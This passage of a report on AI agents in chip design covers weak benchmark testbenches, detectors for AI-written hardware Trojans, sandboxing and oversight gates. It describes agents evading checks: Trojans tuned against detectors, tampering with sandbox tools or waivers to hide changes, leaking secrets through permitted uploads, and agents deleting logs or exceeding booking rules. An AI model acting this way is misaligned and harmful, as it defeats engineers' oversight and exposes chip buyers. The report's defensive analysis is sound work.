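To find out why the official tests had missed these faults, the imec team made single small changes to working designs and reran the tests. CVDP's tests rejected 74% of the changed versions that behaved differently from the originals. Tests from ChipBench, a newer benchmark, rejected 93%. Six of CVDP's test programs could not fail any design, including one that compared its model of the circuit with itself. A faulty stopwatch design had passed by luck, since it failed with 21 of 40 other random starting values.

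A test can also reject a correct design. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) attributes three of its system's six failures to benchmarks whose tests contradict their specifications. In one case, the testbench required a signal that the specification never mentioned.

| Benchmark | Task | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVDP, small projects | Write, change or debug RTL code | 88.7 of 92 on average, or 87.3 with stronger tests |
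| CVDP, large projects | Mostly debugging | 73 of 75, or 64 with stronger tests |
| ChipBench | Write RTL code | 38.3 of 43 on average |
| DVBench | Build a complete verification environment | 21% of 95 |

The first three rows come from ChipArc with Kimi K3, and the DVBench result comes from Codex with GPT-6 Astra. The drop on the large projects occurred partly because the imec team built the stronger tests from the wrong designs it had found in the same run.

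Agents therefore seem much better at passing tests than at deciding what to test, though they have improved at both. When *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) introduced CVDP, the leading models struggled particularly with choosing test inputs, writing the code that checks outputs and writing assertions. A year later HORIZON solved CVDP's testbench tasks, but those are separate exercises, while DVBench requires a full plan for testing a design. *FIXME*, a benchmark of 747 verification tasks from real hardware, also tests the steps separately, from understanding the specification to debugging.

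*LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) reviews three earlier systems that write testbenches, with pass rates of 52%, 70% and 72%. The second, CorrectBench, also checks its own tests for errors. A model writes several rough designs from the same specification, and if most of them disagree with the testbench, CorrectBench treats the testbench as probably wrong and revises it. This is reasonable when the designs contain different mistakes, but language models' errors overlap. If the model misreads the specification in the same way for most of the designs, CorrectBench could change a correct test into an incorrect one.

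### Trojan detectors and AI-made Trojans

Several groups have trained AI systems to find Trojans directly. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model specialised in Verilog to turn each module, and each line in it, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A conventional classifier then learns from labelled examples which lists belong to Trojans. The system reached an F1 score of 0.99 for whole modules and 0.88 to 0.89 for individual lines. F1 combines the share of Trojans found with the share of alarms that were real, and a perfect score is 1.

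These results are strong, but the test was unusual. GPT-4.1 had written all the Trojans, four for each clean design, so about 80% of the modules were infected. If versions of the same circuit appeared in both the training and the test data, the task was even easier.

False alarms would be a serious problem on a real chip. At its published rates, TrojanLoC finds about 792 of the 800 Trojans in a test set of 1,000 modules and raises about eight false alarms on the 200 clean modules, a false alarm rate of roughly 4%. On a chip with 1,000 modules and a single Trojan, the same rate would give about 40 false alarms alongside one correct alarm. Checking 41 modules instead of 1,000 could still be worthwhile, but an alarm would be weak evidence of a Trojan.

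Xiao and colleagues also rank lines by suspicion, and report that the real Trojan lines consistently appear in the top 3% to 5%. In a design of 500,000 lines, a reviewer would have 15,000 to 25,000 lines to read.

The first version of *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), posted in January 2026, reported the opposite result, that AI-made Trojans evade detectors 83% of the time. The review by Knechtel and colleagues repeats that figure. The current version of *TrojanGYM* reports lower rates, averaging 36% and reaching 68.75% for the most successful model, Claude Opus 4.5.

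Four models each tried to put four types of Trojan into four designs, 64 cases in all, with up to four attempts at each. The success rate rose from 12.5% on the first attempt to 36% by the fourth, so an attacker who can test Trojans against a company's detector has a considerable advantage over one who can't.

The paper presents the 36% as a detection rate of 64%, which overstates the detector's performance. In about 40% of cases, the model failed to produce a design that compiled and passed its ordinary tests, and the paper counts these failures as detections. Of Claude Opus 4.5's 16 cases, 11 evaded the detector, four didn't work, and the detector caught only one.

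But Sreekumar and colleagues measured the evasion rate on a different detector, so it doesn't refute TrojanLoC's score. That detector converts the code into a graph of how data moves through the circuit, a method that also did badly in TrojanLoC's comparison. To find out how close to 0.99 TrojanLoC would still score, researchers would have to test it on Trojans that come from other models and are written to fool it.

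### What AI-assisted security review finds

AI systems can also look for accidental flaws, such as the missing lock check. The review by Knechtel and colleagues describes several such systems. In LASHED, a conventional analysis tool flags suspicious code, and a language model uses the context to remove false alarms. In MARVEL, a supervising agent assigns jobs to specialised agents, including one that searches for similar known bugs.

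VeriCWEty, also in that review, classifies code in much the same way as TrojanLoC. Its precision is 89%, meaning that about nine in ten of its alarms match the labels in its test data. Those labels came from a majority vote among language models, so part of that figure may be agreement between AI systems. Precision also doesn't count missed flaws. The tool's 96% accuracy in finding the faulty line may be less impressive than it sounds, because if nearly all lines were clean, a tool that marked every line clean would also be highly accurate.

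*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes a more cautious method that uses GPT-4o. The team first selects the parts of the chip that matter for security. For each part, the model proposes possible bugs based on known types of weakness in the CWE catalogue. It then writes a property that the circuit should satisfy, which engineers can check with an ordinary simulator or formal tool. If a proposed bug isn't real, the check uses some computer time but doesn't lead to an unnecessary edit.

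This also helps with unwritten requirements, because a model can draw on the CWE catalogue to suggest rules missing from the specification. The earlier experiments partly support this, since models wrote much safer code when reminded to analyse security first. But a model can propose the wrong rule, and proving that a design follows it would give engineers false confidence. The method also doesn't help with a weakness for which the model proposes no rule. *SecRTL-Bench* (2026) can be used to measure progress on realistic design blocks, with tasks for detecting, locating and repairing flaws that the researchers planted and confirmed in simulation.

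### Can an agent verify its own work?

Siemens calls its long-running agents "self-verifying" because its simulation engines check their work at every step. These engines are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result, and Siemens describes them as the "ground truth". Its article is marketing and gives no error rates, but the basic idea is sound. A language model's misconceptions or persuasive explanations can't change the delay that a circuit simulator calculates for a given design.

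The engine calculates independently of the agent, but only for the cases the agent gives it. In Siemens's overnight library characterisation, suppose that the chip has to work at −40 °C, some cells fail to simulate properly at that temperature, and the agent responds by removing the −40 °C cases from its list. The engine would calculate every remaining delay correctly, but the library would be unfit for use. Siemens reports nothing of this kind, and the prompt tells the agent to cover all conditions, but nobody is watching to notice if it drops some.

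The evidence gets weaker the more of the question the agent writes:

- If people wrote the tests and the agent can't change them, a pass is independent evidence about everything the tests cover.
- If the agent wrote the tests from the specification, a pass shows that the design and the tests agree, perhaps because both contain the same misreading.
- If the agent can also edit constraints or waive warnings, a clean report may show only that it has removed the complaint.

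Formal proofs can also miss a flaw if an agent restricts the permitted inputs in a way that excludes the failing case. If two restrictions contradict each other, no input satisfies both, and the tool may report that every rule holds. The imec team guarded against this in its comparisons by requiring the outputs to change during the check.

ChipArc is much stricter than the third case. An ordinary program, not the model, runs the tests and decides whether to accept each change, so the agent can't approve its own work. The model also can't see the hidden test code. When the researchers replayed 866 of these decisions from stored records, every one had followed the rules. Yet some of the accepted designs were wrong because the tests were too weak to catch the errors.

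### Hardware already gets stricter checks than most software

Chip companies' checks before manufacture address much of this risk. Youngman and colleagues cite an estimate that verification takes about 47% of engineering effort. Equivalence checking, a type of formal proof, is routine for chips, while most software is never formally proved. In a well-run project, different people write the design and the tests, and both work from the specification. An AI-written block has to pass the same checks as a human-written one.

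Benchmark tests don't represent this process well. A commercial team probably wouldn't accept tests that miss a quarter of small changes, or a test program that can't report a failure. So neither the 44.2% nor the 7% predicts how many faulty AI-written designs would reach a factory. They show how far to trust a pass from a weak testbench, which matters most when an agent works overnight with only that testbench to guide it.

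The argument is less convincing for security. Kande told Semiconductor Engineering that many chip engineers had little awareness of hardware security and concentrated on whether the chip worked. He also warned that a language model may make "very silly" mistakes that an engineer would rarely make. Verification teams choose which special cases to test partly from experience of where people go wrong, so even a thorough test plan could miss a fault in an unexpected place. Strict checking has missed faults before, including one in Intel's Pentium.

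Cadence's ChipStack writes both the RTL code and the testbenches. A company that gives both jobs to one system still runs the same simulators and formal tools, but it no longer has two groups of people reading the specification separately. With two separate readings, someone might have noticed that the buffer was supposed to refuse new data.

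## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and what do they leave?

A company can restore some of that separation by letting an agent write the RTL code while keeping the tests, the timing constraints and the power to release a design out of its reach. Most safeguards likewise limit what an agent can read and change, where it can send data, and what can reach tape-out without somebody else's approval, but they don't make the model more trustworthy.

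| What the safeguard limits | Examples | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | Access to one block and its documents; a list of approved tools | A hidden instruction in a document that the task requires |
| What it changes | Isolated execution; read-only tests and constraints | A harmful edit to the file it has to edit |
| Where it sends data | A list of permitted addresses; passwords held outside the sandbox | Design data inside a request to a permitted address |
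| What reaches tape-out | Checks outside the agent's control; human approval of waivers and releases | A flaw that no check covers and no reviewer notices |

### Identities, versions and protected tests

If an agent has its own account, with keys that expire at the end of the job, the repository shows which changes came from the agent and which from the engineer who started it. The company can also shut off one agent without locking out the engineer.

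Isolated execution means running the agent in a sandbox that restricts its access to the rest of the computer. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents in locked-down environments, runs the agent as an ordinary user that can write only to its project folder, temporary folders and the folders its own software needs. Before the agent starts, tests confirm that forbidden actions fail, even when attempted through common bypasses such as a nested shell, and that permitted actions still work. A chip company would need that last test too, because an overnight simulation is wasted if the simulator can't reach its licence server.

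An approved tool list keeps an agent from connecting to an unknown MCP server, and pinning holds each tool to the exact version the company reviewed. A company can't pin a server that somebody else runs, but it can save a copy of the server's tool descriptions and block the connection if they change. It can also pin a downloadable model. But pinning preserves any faults in the pinned version, so a poisoned model stays poisoned and an old tool doesn't get security fixes.

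Making the tests read-only may not be enough. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training environment in which groups of agents have full control inside their sandbox. Any check that runs there relies on programs such as the shell, which an agent could replace with versions that hide its changes. Comparing the programs' hashes (short fingerprints of their contents) doesn't help, because the programs that calculate the hashes are in the same sandbox. The system therefore keeps reference answers on a separate server, brings hidden tests in only for grading, and logs every tool call outside the sandbox. A chip company could let an agent run tests for feedback, but accept only results from tests run on a clean copy of the design on another machine.

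*Avalon-M1* also points out that isolation limits what a file can do while it runs, not what it contains. A sandbox treats Verilog that leaves a debug port unlocked like any other text file.

### Should an agent have all its user's privileges?

William Wang of ChipAgents wants an agent to have the same privileges as its user. He told Semiconductor Engineering that it was "not okay" for an agent to have "a different set of rules than the human". With matching privileges, an engineer can't use an agent to read a design she couldn't open herself.

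A scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) shows the risk of giving an agent more privileges than the person instructing it. A company gives an agent broad access so that it can install software patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider has no right to delete them. If the agent had been limited to the insider's privileges, the deletion would have failed.

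The objection to giving an agent its user's rights is that they usually exceed what one task needs. Fixing one slow path, for example, requires access to only one block. The company trusts a senior designer with much broader rights partly because she wouldn't unlock a debug port simply to follow an instruction in a supplier's guide, but an agent might.

The NSA describes a real leak through the MCP server for GitHub, a site that hosts code. Users gave the server blanket permission to act for them, which allowed malicious or compromised tools to read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. The users themselves were allowed to do both, so William Wang's rule would not have prevented the leak.

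His rule therefore works better as an upper limit:

agent's rights = rights that the user has **and** the task needs

In practice, the second condition is hard to set. When debugging starts, it is often unclear which block is causing the bug. If the agent has to stop for permission each time it opens a new folder, an overnight run may stall early in the night. Engineers will then be tempted to grant access to everything in advance, which brings back the original problem.

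A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read fairly widely within the user's access rights, write only to the block it is working on, and connect to nothing outside the company except perhaps the model. This prevents most stray edits but protects confidentiality less, because a cloud model's provider still receives whatever the agent reads.

### What the cyber agencies advise

The NSA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 30 April. Six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry in general. They agree with William Wang's critics about privileges, and want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, only the access its task requires, and credentials that expire when the task is done.

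The agencies also recommend approved lists of tools and versions, and preventing agents from writing to logs or changing their own privileges. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and those should include any that are high-impact or hard to reverse. In chip design, tape-out is one such action. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a minor case from August in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not undo the removal.

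The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, that would rule out most of what chip companies now do with them, since the RTL code of an unreleased chip is sensitive. The agencies also want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, but in Siemens's overnight example, the engineer tells the agent to resolve any issues on its own.

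The guidance is less convincing when it suggests having redundant agents check each other's work, because language models tend to make many of the same errors. It does also call for human approval when the stakes are high.

In May, the NSA followed with recommendations for MCP. Several apply directly to chip design:

- Run a local MCP server when the data is private.
- Group tools and models into zones according to how sensitive their data is.
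- Send outgoing traffic through a filter that permits only listed addresses.
- Run each tool in its own sandbox.
- Sign messages and give them an expiry time.
- Log every call with its exact parameters and the identity of the caller.
- Scan the company's network for MCP servers that nobody approved.

A chip company could put the server that holds its process design kit in one zone and a web search tool in another, and never connect the same agent to both. An instruction on a web page would then have no direct route to the factory's data. Signatures can prove that a log came from the company's own simulator and that nobody altered it on the way, but the log may still contain text from a dishonest supplier. The NSA recommends inspecting each tool's output before passing it on, but warns that security products for doing this are at an early stage.

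### What OpenShell enforces

OpenShell, the open-source NVIDIA environment in which Cadence's agent runs, implements many of these recommendations. Siemens also uses it for governance, security and auditing. OpenShell's design starts from the principle that "an agent cannot govern itself" (NVIDIA, 2026), so the controls are outside the agent.

OpenShell denies access by default. Its sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which folders the agent can reach and what its programs can do. NVIDIA says these limits stay fixed once the sandbox exists, but network permissions can change during a run. A separate program, the supervisor, checks each outgoing request against the company's policy. For MCP and some other kinds of traffic, NVIDIA says the supervisor can allow an agent to read from a service but not write to it.

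The supervisor also protects passwords. The agent receives only a placeholder, which the supervisor replaces with the real password after approving the request, so a hidden instruction can't make the agent reveal the password. Another component, the policy prover, uses formal logic to check whether a proposed policy stays within the company's limits. If it doesn't, the prover can identify a specific action that would break them. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell also records every allow or deny decision.

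These controls have an advantage over training a model to resist attacks, because text that can persuade the agent to attempt an upload has no effect on the supervisor's rules. However, the protection depends on the policy that the company or vendor writes, and Siemens's article doesn't describe the policy its agents run under. OpenShell also can't judge whether an edit to a permitted Verilog file is good.

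*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports a test of OpenShell done outside NVIDIA. Singh and Srinivasa ran eight small software tasks, six of them with attacks, twice in each of five configurations. In the 68 of 80 runs that gave valid results, containment stopped the tested attacks that got past a filter on the agent's requests. The study used a single downloadable model and no chip design tools, and Singh and Srinivasa say it doesn't establish general resistance to attack.

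They also showed that data can leak through a permitted route. Some legitimate tasks required the agent to upload a report, so the researchers added a program outside the sandbox to deliver approved requests. When an attack added an encoded secret to a legitimate message, the program delivered the secret too, because it checked only the destination and not the contents. The leak went through the added program, not a flaw in OpenShell, but any policy that checks only the destination has the same weakness.

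Checking an upload's contents worked for a simple message. When Singh and Srinivasa required the upload to match an exact expected text, they blocked both attacks but also rejected two honest messages that were formatted differently. A version that tolerated formatting differences accepted the honest messages and still blocked the attacks, but it was tested in only four runs. This kind of check could suit a short status report, but it wouldn't help with a debugging request that legitimately contains 300 lines of Verilog.

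In August 2026, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in OpenShell itself that could let an attacker escape the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) gives its severity as 9.9 out of 10 and lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) encouraged users to install any necessary updates. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) showed no known exploitation at the time. NVIDIA's current documentation covers a later series, 0.1.x.

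Downing describes the agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens as largely built on Nvidia's technology. A serious flaw in a component they share could expose several vendors' customers at once. A chip company can reduce this danger by running the sandbox on machines that hold only the files for the current task, so an escaped agent finds little else there.

### Standards that already apply to chips

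Some standards that predate today's agents are still useful here. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, requires companies to assess whether a fault in a design tool could introduce an error into the product or let one go undetected, and how likely another step is to prevent or catch that error. A tool needs less evidence that it is reliable if later steps would probably catch its mistakes. DO-254, the equivalent guidance for aircraft electronics, lets a company avoid qualifying a tool if the company independently checks the tool's output.

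This approach suits agents because a company can test a fixed set of checks more easily than it can prove that a language model is reliable. But both documents mainly cover accidental faults, whereas an attacker can look for the errors that the later steps miss.

In 2021, the industry group Accellera released a standard called Security Annotation for Electronic Design Integration, which gives suppliers a common format for listing what a licensed block has to protect and its known security concerns. If a supplier used it to record that a debug port needs a lock, the company buying the block would have a written requirement it could check. The standard doesn't help with concerns the supplier didn't think of.

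Customers can demand more than a standard requires. A carmaker could require its chip supplier to disclose which blocks an agent edited, or to keep the agent's logs for as long as the chip is in use. The Five Eyes agencies describe the standards relevant to agent security as immature, so contracts may have to fill some of the gaps.

### A late design change, gate by gate

Suppose a company is two weeks from taping out a network chip when timing analysis finds a slow path in the DMA controller, the circuit that moves data without using the processor. Before each transfer, the controller checks whether the address is in protected memory, and the check takes slightly too long. The engineer who owns the block asks an agent to fix it.

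The agent adds a register in the middle of the check, which splits the slow path in two and delays the result of the check by one clock cycle. The chip meets its timing target and every permitted transfer still works. But when a program requests a forbidden transfer, the controller sends out one word of protected data before it stops. An attacker could repeat the request at successive addresses and read the whole protected area.

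The company has seven gates between the request and the factory:

| Gate | Who or what approves | Evidence kept | Threats it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | The block's owner, within limits set by an access program | The request, the agent's rights, and the model and tool versions | Use of unapproved models and servers; access to unrelated projects |
| 2. Sandbox | The sandbox's policy | A log of files, commands and refused requests | Uploads to unknown addresses; edits to tests and constraints |
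| 3. Scope | A program that compares the changed files with the request | The complete list of changes | A stray edit, such as unlocking a debug port in another block |
| 4. Tests and proofs | The verification system, using a clean copy | Reports tied to the exact version of the code | Invented results; faults that the tests or rules cover |
| 5. Waivers | The verification lead, who did not request the change | Each waiver and the reason for it | Real failures that the agent or its user calls harmless |
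| 6. Security review | A security engineer from another team | The reviewer's questions, answers and any new rules | Missing protections and sabotage that the reviewer recognises |
| 7. Release | A tape-out board | Signatures, and hashes of the code, netlist and layout | Last-minute substitutions; reports on an older version |

The change passes the first three gates because the agent used its authorized access to edit the correct file. In the earlier hypothetical case, these gates would have stopped the debug port edit that the hidden instruction called for, because it was outside the requested block. They can't stop an edit that follows an instruction to weaken the DMA controller itself.

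At the fourth gate, the timing check passes. The functional tests also pass, because the only test of a forbidden transfer checks that the controller reports an error, which it still does. The equivalence checker reports a difference between the old and new versions, but the engineer expected one because the new register delays a signal by one cycle.

The agent can't waive the difference, so the verification lead has to decide. The explanation she sees, "intended one-cycle delay", is true. If this is her fortieth waiver of the day, she may approve it in a minute. With more time, she might ask what the controller does during that cycle.

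If the security engineer approves code that contains a flaw, later reviewers are unlikely to notice it. The tape-out board can confirm that the layout comes from the approved code, but this check doesn't show whether the code itself is flawed.

A formal tool could have caught the flaw at the fourth gate if the team had written a rule that no protected data may ever leave the controller during a forbidden transfer. If the security engineer finds the flaw instead, she can add that rule and send the change back. The agent could then try again, perhaps by delaying the data by one cycle as well.

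The seven gates check the change itself, so they would work the same way if a poisoned model or a dishonest engineer had caused it. This is a strength, but the company still needs the evidence from each gate to trace the cause.

The gates would also fail if the people who control them colluded. An engineer who can request a change, waive a failed check and approve the security review could bypass the gates alone, so the company has to give those powers to different people.

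Hasty approval is harder to prevent. More approval steps can make it worse if each reviewer assumes the next one will look carefully. A company can help by showing reviewers the change and the failed checks before the agent's summary, since an attacker may have influenced the summary. It could also check how well its reviewers catch mistakes by adding a few known faults to the review queue and counting how many are approved.

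### Matching autonomy to risk

Seven gates are expensive. Suppose the full process costs $40,000 in staff time and delay for each change, and a faulty chip would cost $20 million to correct and manufacture again. The process pays for itself if:

reduction in the chance of a faulty chip × $20 million > $40,000

The full process breaks even if it lowers the chance of a faulty chip by 0.2 percentage points, or prevents one faulty chip for every 500 changes reviewed. That seems worth the cost for a late edit to memory protection. But applying the process to 1,000 routine changes would cost $40 million, twice as much as the failure it was meant to prevent. These figures are invented and leave out the harm to customers from an insecure chip, but they show why a company has to choose where to use its reviewers' time.

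Restrictions also prevent some useful work. In other experiments, Singh and Srinivasa used their own sandbox, which blocked network access. They observed no harm from the attacks, but the agents completed only six of eight honest runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because the remaining runs required an upload.

An agent's permissions are a better guide to its risk than whether it works in design or verification. Semiconductor Engineering suggests that AI is much less risky in verification because more testing follows. That is true of an agent that adds tests to an existing set, but much less true of one that can remove tests or decide when there are enough, because later steps mostly check that the layout matches the code.

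Two tasks at opposite ends of the range show the difference:

| | Summarising test logs | Editing a cryptographic block |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | Logs from one night's tests | The block, its specification and its tests |
| Can change | One summary file | A separate copy of the block's code |
| Can connect to | The model only | A model on the company's own machines |
| Who checks the result | An engineer, when something looks odd | A cryptography specialist, line by line |
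| Likely harm from an error | Wasted time or a missed failure | Exposed keys in every chip sold |
| Sensible autonomy | Can run unattended | Proposes changes but can't merge them |

Summarising logs is low-risk only with these limits. The logs may reveal details of the design and contain an attacker's instructions, so giving the summariser a command shell would make it riskier. The simulator should also report the number of failed tests directly to the engineer. A bad summary may then send her to the wrong bug, but it can't make a failed run look like a pass.

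A cryptographic block needs closer supervision because an edit can expose its secret key even if the outputs stay correct. Some blocks use masking, which splits a secret into random parts and processes them separately so that the chip's power consumption doesn't reveal the secret. An agent trying to save area might treat the extra circuitry as waste and recombine the parts early. The smaller circuit would produce exactly the same outputs, so equivalence checking can pass, but an attacker who measures the chip's power use may be able to recover the key.

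An agent can still help with a masked block, for example by writing extra tests or explaining a failed proof. If it proposes an edit, a specialist should check that the masking survives both in the RTL and after synthesis, since synthesis tools can also remove logic that appears redundant. The team can then run the block on an FPGA and measure its power use before tape-out, but the finished chip may leak differently, so the team will need to measure it again.
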